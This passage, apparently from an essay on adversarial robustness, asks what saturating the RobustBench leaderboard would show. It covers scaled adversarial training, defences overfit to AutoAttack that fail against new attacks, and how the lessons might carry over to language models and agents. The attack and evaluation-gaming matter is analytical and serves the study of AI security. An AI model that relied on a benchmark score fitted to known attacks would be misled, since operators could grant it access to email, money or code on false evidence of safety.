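| Removal of invalid images | Stays high | Unchanged, because the model is the same |

More data and computation have driven most of the recent progress. Zaremba and colleagues cite AdvXL, an image classifier with about a billion weights trained on about five billion examples. It reached a robust accuracy of 71% on ImageNet at 4/255, more than ten points above earlier work, and a clean accuracy of 83.9%. If scaling alone saturated the leaderboard, that would show that adversarial training can solve a worst-case problem with known boundaries. An assistant that reads strangers' pictures could benefit directly if its developers could afford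 to train its image encoder the same way.

Scaling adversarial training would not tell developers which attacks to train on. Zaremba and colleagues point out that the method requires developers to know which changes an attacker may make. The Lp ball defines those changes for pixels, but nobody can list them in advance for a system that browses the web and writes code. Scaling might also cost too much for a general system.

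A score that came from fitting a defence to AutoAttack would be almost no evidence of security. The 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke show what this can look like, since they stopped nearly all the old attacks but failed almost completely against new ones. RobustBench invites adaptive attacks as a safeguard against this problem. Without that safeguard, operators of a capable system could trust the score and give the system access to email, money or code that they would otherwise have withheld.

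The third possibility, which Goodfellow originally hoped for, is a simple idea that solves the problem inside the ball and also works on inputs that researchers cannot label. He recommended looking for indirect methods, which never train on the attack, because they seemed most likely to generalise. The leading networks still train on the attacks that the benchmark uses.

A high score reached in that way would be the most promising result for capable AI. Evaluators could recognise it by testing the same model against attacks that its developers had never considered. If the model withstood them, evaluators would have a reason to test the principle on language models and agents, though it might not work there. Extra reasoning has some of the right features, since it needs no training on the attack and improves ordinary performance. But the image tests by Zaremba and colleagues used pictures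 that were naturally difficult or had been designed to fool another system, and both are much weaker than a white-box attack. Extra reasoning also does not settle cases in which the rules are unclear.

Organisers could raise scores by removing the attacked pictures that people also mislabel, which are much of the reason scores are predicted to peak near 90%. This would make the benchmark fairer, but the models would be as vulnerable as before. Language-model evaluators could similarly keep only requests that clearly break a policy. Their scores would be easier to trust, but attackers could still use ambiguous requests, against which extra reasoning protected Zaremba and colleagues' models least.
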